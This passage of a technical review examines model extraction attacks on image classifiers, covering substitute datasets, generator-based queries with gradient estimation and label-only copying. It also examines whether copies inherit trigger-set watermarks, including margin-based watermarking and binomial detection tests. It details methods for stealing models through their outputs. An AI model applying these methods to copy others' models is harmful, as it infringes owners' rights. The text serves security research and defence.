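| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 47.3% (MNIST) | 37.6% | 82.9% |

The often-quoted best case for a substitute dataset, 0.97 of the source model's accuracy, comes from the first row, in which the copier sent animals and vehicles to a classifier of house numbers. The worst comes from sending handwritten digits to a clothing classifier, where the copy reached 0.52 of the source model's accuracy. (The paper's background section gives 0.41 for this case, but in its results that figure belongs to random pixels.)

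Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the clothing failure to how different digits and clothes look. That can't be the full explanation, because CIFAR-10 photographs don't look like house numbers or traffic signs either. The variety of the images used for copying fits the results better. CIFAR-10 has many shapes, colours and textures, so it probably exercises most of the features that a traffic-sign classifier uses. MNIST contains only white strokes on black and works badly on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST models. This explanation is plausible but not established, because no experiment here varied similarity and variety separately.

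### Generating queries where the models disagree

A copier with no suitable images can train a network to make them. Truong and colleagues and Kariyappa and colleagues developed this idea independently, and their methods are much alike. A *generator* is a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $X(z)$. With $f$ for the source model, $g$ for the surrogate and $L$ for a measure of how much their answers differ, the two networks under the copier's control have opposite objectives:

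$$\min_g \max_X \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L\big(f(X(z)),\, g(X(z))\big)\big].$$

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The generator produces a batch of images, and the copier compares the source model's answers with the surrogate's.
2. The copier adjusts the generator so that its next images cause more disagreement.
3. The generator makes new images, and the surrogate trains to match the source model's answers on them.
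4. In *MAZE*, the surrogate also trains again on stored answers from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget them. This costs no queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

The images only have to expose differences between the two models, so they don't have to look like anything recognizable. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to produce images that expose new differences.

The second step is the difficult one. To adjust the generator, the copier needs to know how the disagreement changes when each pixel changes, and that depends on the source model's hidden weights. The copier can estimate it by changing the image slightly in a random direction $u$ and querying again. For an image with $d$ pixel values (3,072 in CIFAR-10), a step size $\epsilon$ and $m$ random directions, the estimate is

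$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{d\,\big(L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)\big)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

The rest of the calculation goes through the generator, whose weights the copier knows.

These estimates take many queries. In *MAZE*, each round adjusts the generator once and the surrogate five times, with batches of 128 images and ten random directions. Adjusting the generator takes 11 queries per image and each surrogate adjustment takes one, so a round uses $128 \times 16 = 2{,}048$ queries. Less than a third of these train the surrogate directly. Truong and colleagues used a single direction, which raises that share to 71%. A single direction gives a very rough estimate, but the estimate always points towards more disagreement. When they randomly reversed the estimate half the time, the surrogate's accuracy never rose above 20%.

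Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million. For SVHN, 2 million queries were enough for 95.2%. The usual KL loss, which gives very weak training signals once the models nearly agree, produced only 76.7% on CIFAR-10. The 88.1% came from a loss that measures the gap between the two models' raw scores, which the copier can recover from the probabilities up to a constant. Truong and colleagues also tried to reproduce *MAZE* on CIFAR-10 and got only 45.6%, compared with the published 89.9%. The *MAZE* team had declined to share its code, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

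*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes copying without real data as the hardest setting. But in these experiments, copying the CIFAR-10 model worked far better with generated images than with SVHN's house numbers (88.1% against 66.6%). The main reason may be that the generator method used twenty million queries, over 270 times the size of SVHN's training set. Shafran and colleagues note that this method does much worse with fewer queries.

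Using a ready-made image generator avoids the repeated queries needed to train one. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) copies CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers using Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes pictures from text prompts. The copier sends each picture once, records only the hard label and trains the surrogate entirely on these labelled pictures. The copier has no real images, but Stable Diffusion was trained on huge numbers of real photographs, so the queries may still closely resemble the source model's training data.

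### When the copier receives only labels

Hard labels are a particular problem for a generator trained on disagreement. *MAZE* and Truong's method both change an image slightly and measure the effect on the source model's probabilities. Such a small change almost never alters the top label, so with hard labels the copier usually can't tell which direction to change the image in.

One remedy is to choose images using the surrogate alone, since the copier knows its weights. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, note that earlier label-only methods tend to generate images that the surrogate classifies with high confidence. The source model usually gives these images the same label, so the query is wasted. Images near the surrogate's decision boundary are more useful, because the two models are more likely to disagree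 there.

Their generator therefore has three aims. First, the surrogate should assign each image to a chosen class. Second, the surrogate's outputs for the different classes should have a small variance, which pushes the image towards the boundary. With three classes, the probabilities (1, 0, 0) have a variance of about 0.22, (0.5, 0.5, 0) about 0.06, and an even split zero. On its own, this second aim would push all the images to the point where every class ties, so a third term rewards differences between images of the same class, which spreads them along the boundaries.

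Pei and colleagues also get more training examples without more queries. When the surrogate and the source model give an image the same label, the image probably lies some distance from the source model's boundary, so a flipped or slightly rotated version will usually keep that label. They add these versions to the surrogate's training data and give more weight to images on which the models disagree. They report better results than earlier methods on five datasets, using fewer queries.

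Hard labels also weaken copying with real photographs, but how much varies widely by task. When Atli and colleagues replaced soft labels with hard ones, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% on birds and from 71.1% to 53.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% on traffic signs. They attribute the biggest losses to large numbers of classes, since a single label then discards more information. That fits the result for birds, but CIFAR-10 lost more accuracy than traffic signs despite having ten classes rather than 43.

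Recovering the weights directly needs no generator, but researchers still mostly demonstrate it on small networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), for example, tests its method on a fully connected network and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

### What the copier's own data contribute

Shafran and colleagues argue that much of the apparent success of copying comes from data the copier already has. They gave copiers different shares of a CIFAR-10 model's training images. With no other queries, the surrogate reached 79.2% accuracy using 10% of the images and 92.1% using 50%, compared with 95.5% for the source model. The copiers then added queries of random pixels, house numbers or CIFAR-100 images until the total number of queries equalled the size of the full training set. This improved accuracy by up to 50% for a copier with 1% of the training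 images, but by at most 1.4% for a copier with half of them.

Soft labels, hard labels and the true labels gave nearly the same accuracy when used as training targets on the source model's own training images, and the surrogate learned equally fast from each. One would expect this if the source model is nearly certain about those images. Soft labels did help when the copier had few of them and relied on very different images. Like the result with the missing 3s, this suggests that the small probabilities matter most when the queries leave out what the copier wants to learn.

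From this, Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the threat. A copier who already has suitable images could pay someone to label them, which would cost about $2,400 for all of CIFAR-10. Using 20 million generated queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than $0.00012. They acknowledge that copying can still be worthwhile where labels are expensive, as in medicine. Their argument is about cost, and they don't dispute that generated queries can copy the model.

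A more direct test is to make the source model's answers on unrelated inputs useless, which *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposed as a defence. The system gives its normal answer when the source model is confident. When the model isn't confident, which is typical for unrelated images, a second network trained to be wrong supplies the answer. This reduced surrogates' accuracy by up to 40% and reduced accuracy for ordinary users by less than 0.5%. On a set of 17 kinds of flower, surrogates reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that added misleading changes to every answer.

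Occasional random errors would be much less effective. Pei and colleagues prove that if a copier can learn the source model from $q$ correct answers with failure probability $\delta$, then answers that are each wrong with probability at most $\phi < 1/2$ still suffice, with failure probability $2\delta$, after

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\phi)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. An error rate of 10% makes the first factor 12.5, and 40% makes it 200. The guarantee disappears when some inputs get wrong answers at least half the time, and a network trained to be wrong on unrelated images is meant to do exactly that.

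Shafran and colleagues used a similar system as an experimental control. The system's false answers were consistent across nearby inputs and statistically hard to distinguish from real ones, so the copier couldn't easily filter them out. Copiers with few training images lost the most accuracy, falling close to what they could get from those images alone, and sometimes below it, because their copies had learned boundaries that didn't exist in the original model. Even 20 million generated queries produced worse copies than they did against the unmodified model. Unrelated images are useful queries only if the source model applies the same features to them as to its own kind of data.

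## Random-label trigger inputs that copies do not inherit

Random labels on a few odd inputs have little connection to the features a classifier normally uses. For example, the way a network distinguishes frogs from trucks doesn't reveal that it classifies one particular abstract picture as an "automobile". So copies usually inherit few or none of these triggers, even when the copier has excellent data.

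### Planting a hundred arbitrary answers

Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images to use as triggers and assigned each a random class. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, but added two triggers to every batch, the small group of examples used for each weight update. Large networks can easily memorise a hundred arbitrary pairs, and this marked network gave the assigned label for every trigger. Its test accuracy was 93.81%, compared with 93.42% for a network trained without triggers. On CIFAR-100, the marked network again matched all the triggers and lost about a third of a percentage point in accuracy. Unmarked networks matched 7% of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, close to the 10% and 1% expected from guessing.

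The owner also has to prove that they chose the triggers and labels before releasing the model. Otherwise anyone could send odd pictures to a stranger's model, write down its answers and present them as planted labels. The owner therefore publishes a cryptographic commitment before the release, which is a code that hides the triggers and their labels but stops the owner from changing them later.

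Adi and colleagues wanted the mark to survive further training by a thief who has the network itself. Their definition of a durable mark does not cover a thief who trains a new model from scratch, because such a thief can always end up with an accurate model that lacks the mark. Copying a model from its answers involves training a new model from scratch.

### Counting the matches

Adi and colleagues accept a suspect model as a copy only if it matches nearly all the triggers. A binomial test can detect much weaker inheritance. Suppose there are $K$ triggers and $C$ classes, and the owner draws each trigger's label independently and uniformly at random. A model that has nothing to do with the owner then matches each trigger with probability $1/C$. This is true even if that model puts all the triggers in the same class, because the randomness comes from the labels. The probability of at least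 $m$ matches is

$$p = \sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j}\left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{K-j}.$$

With 50 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model has a just over 0.1% chance of getting 13 or more matches and a 0.029% chance of getting 14 or more, so the threshold at the 0.001 level is 14. A copy that inherited a fifth of the triggers and guessed on the rest would average 14 matches.

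*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (October 2026) checked this test by running it 36,000 times per dataset with triggers unrelated to the tested model. At the 0.001 level, false alarms occurred in 0.014 to 0.067% of trials, as the formula predicts. The formula requires each trigger's label to be drawn separately at random. If all the triggers share one label, an unrelated model that puts them in one class matches either all of them or none.

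### Accurate copies that match at chance level

The same study contains the clearest failure. The owner trained on 72% of each training set and kept 8% for validation, and the copier had the remaining 20%. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the owner trained on 43,200 images and the copier had 12,000 others. The 50 triggers were synthetic geometric patterns with random labels, and the owner repeated each of them about nine times in the training data.

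The copier sent only the 12,000 images, recorded hard labels and trained a fresh network with the same architecture. The team also ran the experiment on ISOLET (recordings of spoken letters) and UCI-HAR (motion readings from smartphones). The figures for the ordinary neural networks are averages over three runs.

| Data | Source model's matches out of 50 | Copy's fidelity | Copy's matches out of 50 | Expected by chance | Needed at the 0.001 level |
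|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.0 | 98.51% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.7 | 91.59% | 5.3 | 5.0 | 14 |
| ISOLET | 50.0 | 93.46% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 8 |
| UCI-HAR | 50.0 | 90.82% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 18 |

No copy passed in any run, even at the looser 0.01 level, which requires 11 matches when there are ten classes. The averages also suggest that the copies inherited few triggers, if any. Chance alone would make the average of three MNIST runs vary by about 1.2 matches either way, so a score of 5.0 is consistent with two or three inherited triggers but hardly more.

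Data of the same kind and the right architecture were therefore not enough to pass on the triggers.

The study's main subject is hyperdimensional classifiers, which make it easier to see why. Such a classifier uses a fixed rule to turn each input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$ of 10,000 numbers. It keeps one vector of the same length, called a prototype, for each class, and picks the class whose prototype points most nearly in the direction of $h(x)$. In the simplest version, a prototype is the sum of the vectors of that class's training examples. If the owner adds a trigger $t$ to a class $R$ times, its prototype changes from $c$ to $c + R\,h(t)$. The inner products that decide the classification become

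$$\langle h(t),\, c + R\,h(t)\rangle = \langle h(t), c\rangle + R\,\|h(t)\|^2,$$

$$\langle h(x),\, c + R\,h(t)\rangle = \langle h(x), c\rangle + R\,\langle h(x), h(t)\rangle,$$

for the trigger and for an ordinary input $x$. In 10,000 dimensions, the vectors of very different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so $\langle h(x), h(t)\rangle$ is close to zero. Planting the trigger greatly raises the trigger's own score for the class but barely changes the scores of ordinary inputs. The labels of ordinary inputs therefore carry almost no trace of it.

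This simplest version didn't learn the triggers reliably at the dose that worked for neural networks. Two refined versions, which adjust their prototypes only after a mistake, matched 47.7 to 50 triggers on average. Copies of the refined versions agreed with their source models on 87 to 95% of inputs but also failed the test every time.

Neural networks have no rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, but another experiment in the study suggests that something similar happens in them. The team continued training the marked networks on the copier's images, and the networks still matched 50.0 triggers on MNIST and 49.7 on Fashion-MNIST. The copier's data therefore don't conflict with the planted labels, but a network trained on these data from scratch can't learn those labels.

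### Wrong labels on ordinary photographs

Geometric patterns look nothing like digits or clothes. *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a copy inherits triggers that do look like the copier's queries. The triggers were 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label. Kim, Lee and colleagues trained the source model on these and the rest of its training images together, without treating the triggers differently. The copier then queried the source model with its own training images, excluding the triggers, and trained a new network of the same architecture on the answers.

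| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 93.10% | 100% |
| Surrogate | 90.60% | 0% |

The copier had as much data overlap as possible, and the triggers came from the same collection of photographs as the queries, so a lack of suitable data can't explain this failure.

The baseline here is also zero, compared with 10% for the geometric patterns. A photograph of a frog has a correct label, and a network that learned from thousands of other frogs will usually give it. A surrogate with 90.6% accuracy gets about nine in a hundred such photographs wrong, and those errors are spread over nine classes, so it should match about one planted label in a hundred by chance. Kim and colleagues confirmed that networks trained without the triggers also matched none of the planted labels.

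An earlier scheme trains the source model so that the mark survives small changes to its weights. In a later test on CIFAR-10, the source model had 95.67% trigger accuracy, but copies had only 7.67% when trained with soft labels and 6.33% with hard labels, compared with 1.67% for unmarked models. Protecting the mark against weight changes evidently does little to pass it on to a copy, which learns new weights from the source model's answers.

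### What earlier comparisons found

For several years, designers of these schemes rarely tested them against copying. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined 11 schemes and found that only one of the original papers had tested for it. Lee, Song and colleagues used each scheme to mark models trained on five datasets, then copied the models by querying them with half of the test images plus images from another dataset. The added images were clothing for the MNIST model and CIFAR-100 photographs for the traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 models. Copies of the models trained on the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, lost too much accuracy to be informative. Results for five of the schemes show how much the outcome varied.

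| Triggers | Copy's trigger accuracy: MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels (Adi and colleagues) | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| Ordinary images with altered labels | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Images with a visible mark | 83% | 0% | 2% |
| Images with added noise, one shared label | 0.2% | 59% | 4% |
| Images from an unrelated domain, one shared label | 99.8% | 100% | 95% |

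The second row agrees with the result for mislabelled photographs. The last row is the main exception. With 10, 43 and 10 classes, the chance that an unmarked model would put all the unrelated images in the planted class on all three datasets is about 1 in 4,300. Entangled watermarks, which tie the triggers to ordinary features, also survived well on MNIST and partly on the other two datasets.

Lee and colleagues treat a mark as lost if trigger accuracy falls below 80%, so by their standard the abstract images failed everywhere. But by the binomial test, with 100 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model would get 24 or more matches only about four times in 100,000. Even the weakest of the three copies therefore probably inherited some of the triggers, unlike the copies in the October 2026 study. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is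 that Lee and colleagues' copier also sent images from outside the source model's task. Those images may be closer to abstract pictures than digits or traffic signs are.

In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) also tested 11 schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Seven of the schemes use trigger inputs with planted labels. The researchers estimated thresholds from 20 to 30 unmarked models per dataset. The threshold for the abstract images on CIFAR-10 was about 15% of the triggers. The copier had all the training images but not their labels.

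On both datasets, copies fell below the threshold for the abstract images, the visible marks, the noise and the unrelated images, whether or not they had the source model's architecture. Entangled watermarks survived copying with the same architecture on both datasets, and a scheme that puts its mark in the answers survived on CIFAR-10. Lukas and colleagues argue that the cost of training from scratch gives an owner little protection. Training an ImageNet model took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, which cost $43 to rent.

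Their most surprising result was that copies kept almost all the CIFAR-10 marks, including the abstract images, when the copier sent photographs from the general collection OpenImages instead of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, these copies were too inaccurate to judge. The result suggests that a query set with less data overlap can pass on more triggers, but it needs some caution because their summary also counts a scheme as robust if the copy loses more than five points of accuracy.

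*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) also found an exception, in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as linked products or papers. A copy with the same architecture, trained on the source model's softened probabilities, typically had 70% trigger accuracy on a dataset called Computers, where guessing gives 2%, and had 100% on another, PubMed, where guessing gives 20%. But *GraphIP-Bench* also found that success under one copying method didn't carry over to a wider range of methods. It flags two runs on Computers in which the source model had collapsed to giving the same answer for every input, which any copy can match.

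### Out of reach or too isolated

These failures have two main explanations, and the classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 illustrates both. If a copier queries only numbers up to 0.8, the classifier's exception is *out of reach*. If the copier queries the whole range but happens to miss the exception, it is an *isolated point* that a new model labels the same way as the numbers around it.

How to make copies inherit the triggers depends on which explanation is correct. If the queries used for copying don't come close to the triggers, more varied queries should help. If the triggers are isolated points, the source model has to give the planted label over a wider region.

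*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* attributes its results to the copier's images, which covered the boundaries between digits or between types of clothing but never came near the geometric patterns used as triggers. Chance-level matching fits this explanation, since the queries didn't train the copy to favour any particular label for a pattern. But the study didn't vary the queries, so it doesn't test the explanation directly.

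The older comparisons come closer to such a test. When Lee and colleagues included outside photographs among the queries, the CIFAR-10 copies gave the shared trigger label to 95% of the unrelated trigger images. A similar mark fell below the threshold when Lukas and colleagues' copier used only CIFAR-10 images. The OpenImages result fits the same pattern. The training methods or the accuracy of the copies also differed in each comparison, so none isolates the effect of the queries, but together they make a reasonable case that it matters whether the queries reach the triggers.

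A shared label probably makes copying the trigger behaviour easier. The source model can learn the label through one broad rule, such as classifying anything that looks like handwriting as "dog", and a single query covered by that rule gives information about every trigger. With random labels, the model has to memorise each trigger separately, so its answer to a query near one trigger gives no information about the others.

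For mislabelled photographs, the isolated-point explanation fits better. Kim and colleagues argue that plain training pushes these triggers away from other examples in the network's internal features and leaves them close to the decision boundary. The copy then learns from other photographs of frogs to label the trigger a frog too. They illustrate this with a small two-class example in which the copy puts the trigger back in its original class. They found stronger evidence when they widened the margin around each trigger, and copies made with the same queries kept many of the planted labels.

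A wide margin alone may not be enough, though. Lee and colleagues measured how far they had to change CIFAR-10 triggers before the source model's label changed. The distances were larger for noisy and unrelated images than for two schemes that were easy to remove by further training, and they concluded that distance from the boundary makes a mark more robust. But when they copied the models, trigger accuracy was only 4% for the noisy images, about as low as for those two schemes (2% and 6%), and 95% for the unrelated images. Their measurements may explain why a mark survives further training of the same network, but not which marks pass to a new one.

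The distance between triggers and ordinary inputs in the network's features may connect the two explanations. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) measured how much the source model's internal representations of the two overlap, for several watermarks and backdoors. The more they overlapped, the more often the copy gave the planted labels. For the backdoors, this rate dropped sharply when the overlap score was below 0.3. The trigger's appearance mattered much less, and the copy inherited even the response to a sticker pasted onto an image when the overlap was high enough.

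This is a correlation, but it fits both kinds of failure. A geometric pattern is far from the queries in pixels and probably also in features. A mislabelled frog looks like many of the queries, but the source model can only give it a different label by treating it differently from other frogs. Adding more frog photographs to the query set would therefore do little to pass the mislabelled frog's planted label on to the copy.

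## Trigger inputs with a wide margin, copied through house-number images

Kim and colleagues wanted copies of a model to inherit its planted labels, such as "truck" for a photograph of a frog. Their method, margin-based watermarking, trains the source model to give the planted label to the trigger and also to slightly altered versions of it. Copies then inherited most of the planted labels, even when the copier queried the source model only with pictures of house numbers.

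### Training on the most damaging small change

The owner has a set $D$ of ordinary training examples and a set $T$ of triggers $x$ with planted labels $y'$. Write $f_\theta$ for the source model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the usual classification loss, which is small when the model gives the desired label a high probability. The owner then looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y')\in T}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y'\big).$$

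$\delta$ is a change to the trigger's pixel values, $\epsilon$ is the most any pixel value may change, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the triggers get. The inner maximum trains the source model to give the planted label even to the most damaging version of each trigger within that limit. Without it, this is the plain training that left copies with none of the planted labels. Kim and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 5/255, or five brightness levels out of 255, a change that is hard to see.

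Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so the owner approximates it at every training step.

1. Starting from the unaltered trigger, the owner calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.
2. The owner moves every value one brightness level in the harmful direction, then recalculates and repeats. After five rounds, no value has moved by more than five levels.
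3. The owner adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these altered triggers and on a batch of ordinary images.

This is adversarial training, which engineers normally apply to all the training images to make a model harder to fool. Here the owner applies it only to the triggers.

For a linear classifier, one can work out the effect exactly. Suppose the model gives the planted label whenever the score $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$ is positive. The most damaging change lowers every pixel value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one, which reduces the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Plain training only needs $s(x) > 0$, but margin-based training needs

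$$s(x) > \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with weights of average size 0.01, the trigger's score must exceed about 0.6. A copy will then still give the planted label if its score for the trigger is off by less than 0.6.

### How copies inherit regions that no query reaches

This safety buffer helps only if the copy's score for the trigger is already close to the source model's. The copier's queries will practically never fall inside the widened regions, because two different photographs almost always differ by more than five brightness levels in at least one of their 3,072 values. So widening can't help here by catching more queries, as it would in the one-dimensional example with an exception from 0.90 to 0.91.

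Kim and colleagues argue that widening the margin works by changing the network's internal features. A network can memorise a single mislabelled frog from details found only in that picture. Margin-based training keeps altering whichever details currently support the label "truck", so memorising them is no longer enough, and the network learns to represent the frog much as it represents ordinary trucks. A copy that learns to recognise trucks from the source model's answers therefore also learns to label this frog a truck. In their two-class example, margin-based training moves the mislabelled point among the points of its assigned class, and it stays there in the copy.

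Some evidence also comes from real networks. A network's *energy* for an image, $-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, is low when at least one class score $z_j$ is high, and engineers use it to detect images unlike the training data. In one source model, the average energy was −7.7 for ordinary images and −15.1 for the triggers, so the model responded more strongly to the triggers. In a copy made with soft labels, the averages were −7.2 for ordinary images, −7.4 for triggers that kept their planted label and −6.2 for triggers that lost it. The copy therefore responded to the inherited triggers about as strongly as to ordinary images. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because low energy shows only that the network responds strongly, and the features behind the response could still be different.

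Varying the margin's width is a more direct test. When Kim and colleagues increased $\epsilon$ from one brightness level to eight, copies kept more of the planted labels, but the source model became less accurate on ordinary images. Even at eight levels, copies didn't reproduce the planted label for every trigger, apparently because the source model couldn't be trained to have a wide enough margin on all of them. Using more than 100 triggers also made the source model less accurate.

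The planted labels don't have to be plausible. Kim and colleagues tried giving each trigger the wrong label with the highest probability under an ordinary network, and then the one with the lowest. Both times, the source model learned all the triggers, and copies gave the planted labels for many of them.

### Changing the queries and changing the architecture

Kim and colleagues again used 100 mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs as triggers in the main experiments, and repeated each experiment three times. The source model was a ResNet-34, a common image network with 34 layers. Every surrogate started from its own random weights, so shared initialisation can't explain the results.

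The source model gave all 100 planted labels and had 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the table, the figures after ± are standard deviations over the three runs.

| Queries | Answers used for training | Surrogate | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels | ResNet-34 | 91.2% | 82.0 ± 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels and true labels | ResNet-34 | 93.1% | 72.7 ± 6.7% |
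| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | ResNet-34 | 91.9% | 51.3 ± 4.9% |
| SVHN | Soft labels | ResNet-34 | 64.0% | 72.0 ± 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels | VGG11 | 86.0% | 32.0 ± 7.2% |

The baseline from unmarked control networks is again zero. The method also worked on CIFAR-100, where copies had 70.7% trigger accuracy with soft labels and 40.0% with hard labels.

The fourth row is the most relevant to data overlap. House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles that the source model learned from, or like the triggers, which are also photographs of animals and vehicles. The copy made by querying with house numbers still gave 72 of the 100 planted labels, more than the copy that learned from hard labels on CIFAR-10 images did. In this experiment, detailed answers from the source model therefore helped more than similar images.

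The last row changes only the surrogate's architecture, to VGG11, an older and shallower network with 11 layers. Its trigger accuracy was 50 points lower than the ResNet-34 copy's, while switching to house numbers lowered trigger accuracy by only ten points. Switching to house numbers had the larger effect on ordinary images, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy by 27 points, compared with only five for VGG11.

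One possible reason is that the trigger lies close to ordinary trucks only in the source model's own features. A surrogate with the same architecture is likely to develop similar features, even when trained on unusual queries. A different architecture can learn to label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly using other features, and in those the mislabelled frog may still lie close to ordinary frogs. Kim and colleagues say only that a different architecture makes it harder to generalise to the triggers. They tried just one alternative, VGG11, which differs from ResNet-34 in both depth and design, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

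*T2S* reports a similar contrast for a different kind of watermark. When the copier queried a CIFAR-10 source model with three other photograph collections, trigger accuracy stayed between 99.8 and 100%. When the surrogate was a transformer, a newer type of network, trigger accuracy fell to 80.5% or 85.2%, depending on the model. A surrogate from another family of convolutional networks, the same broad type as the source model, lost no trigger accuracy. But VGG11 is convolutional too, so sharing that type doesn't guarantee that a copy inherits the triggers. The three collections contain everyday photographs, which differ much less from CIFAR-10 images than house numbers do.

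### How far the house-number result can be trusted

The SVHN copy gave the planted label on 72 of the 100 triggers, and its low accuracy can't explain this result. It got 36% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs wrong, so if it treated the triggers like any other photographs, it would get about 36 of them wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about four would match the planted label by accident. Even if every error matched, the total would be only about 36.

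The control networks were less suitable here than for the other copies, because they were trained directly on CIFAR-10 and were presumably much more accurate than the SVHN copy. A closer control would be a copy of an unmarked source model made with SVHN queries. It would probably not change the conclusion, because 72 is far above what accidental errors could produce.

The trigger labels transferred to the SVHN copy about as well as the labels of ordinary photographs did. The source model labelled 87.8% of the test images correctly and the copy 64.0%, so the copy kept at most 73% of the source model's correct labels, compared with 72% of the planted ones. We would expect this if the source model represents the triggers like ordinary members of their assigned classes.

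With only three runs, the ten-point gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN queries has a p-value of about 0.1 under a standard t-test, so the true effect of using house numbers might be smaller or larger than it seems. The 40-point gap between the SVHN copy and the VGG11 copy has a p-value of about 0.002, so the finding that the architecture mattered more than the data is unlikely to be chance, at least for this pair of changes.

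The VGG11 copy would still be easy to identify. An unrelated model can match a randomly chosen wrong label at most one time in nine on average, so its chance of matching 32 or more out of 100 is below one in a million.

It is less certain how widely the result applies. SVHN is only one distant dataset, and its images, like CIFAR-10's, are colour photographs with edges, shading and texture. Handwritten digits were much worse than house numbers for copying an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, and fewer triggers might also carry over to a copy trained on them. The SVHN copier received soft labels, and hard labels lowered the result by 31 points even with CIFAR-10 queries. A CIFAR-10 model may give most house numbers one of a few labels, which would leave a copier with hard labels even less to learn from. Kim and colleagues changed the data and the architecture separately, but a real copier might easily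 change both at once.

The wide margins also lowered the source model's accuracy by about five points. The same network reached 93.1% when it learned the triggers by plain training. Copies made with CIFAR-10 queries recovered most of that loss. Those trained with soft labels were more than three points more accurate than the source model and still gave the planted label on 82% of the triggers. The widened regions evidently cause mistakes on ordinary images that copies don't fully reproduce.

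### Mixed photographs and closer copies

An appendix to the study again compares familiar and foreign queries, this time using triggers that were each the average of two or five CIFAR-10 photographs. Each trigger had a random label that matched none of its photographs, so an average of a bird and a horse might be labelled "cat".

| | Two photographs per trigger | Five photographs per trigger |
|---|---|---|
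| Source model's CIFAR-10 accuracy | 79.3% | 44.8% |
| Trigger accuracy of copy, CIFAR-10 queries | 67% | 83% |
| Trigger accuracy of copy, CIFAR-100 queries | 89% | 85% |

With two photographs per trigger, house-number images passed on more of the planted labels than data similar to the source model's own. With five, the difference was too small to be meaningful, and the source model was too inaccurate to be useful. Kim and colleagues don't report the spread of these figures. Standard deviations in their main experiments ranged from 1 to 10 points, so the 22-point gap with two photographs is probably real, but the experiment needs repeating.

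*T2S* also found slightly higher trigger accuracy with some foreign queries, and suggests that the ordinary task competes with the watermark during the source model's training. The ordinary task may therefore partly suppress the watermark on familiar images, but not on unfamiliar kinds. Alternatively, CIFAR-100 photographs may often fall between the ten classes, in which case the source model's soft labels on them would show how it handles mixtures of features like those in the mixed triggers. Neither source tests these explanations.

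True labels had the opposite effect. Copies trained on both the source model's answers and the true labels of CIFAR-10 images had only 42% trigger accuracy with two photographs per trigger and 10% with five. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 90%, well above either source model's. The true labels probably correct the source model's mistakes near the triggers, including the planted labels.

If copies lose triggers because they reproduce the decision boundary imperfectly, a more exact copy should keep more of them. Kim and colleagues tested this by altering each query $x$ before training on it. They looked for the small change that most altered the source model's answer,

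$$\delta^*(x) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big),$$

and trained the surrogate $g$ to match $f$ at $x+\delta^*(x)$. These altered queries lie close to the source model's decision boundary or across it. Trigger accuracy rose to 98.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The copy's accuracy on ordinary images was 84.9%, below the source model's 89.5%, so this copy no longer improved on the original.

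This supports the link between copying the boundary and inheriting the triggers. The method isn't a realistic way to copy a model, though, because finding $\delta^*$ requires knowing how the source model's output changes with each pixel. A copier who sees only the model's answers would have to estimate that with many extra queries.

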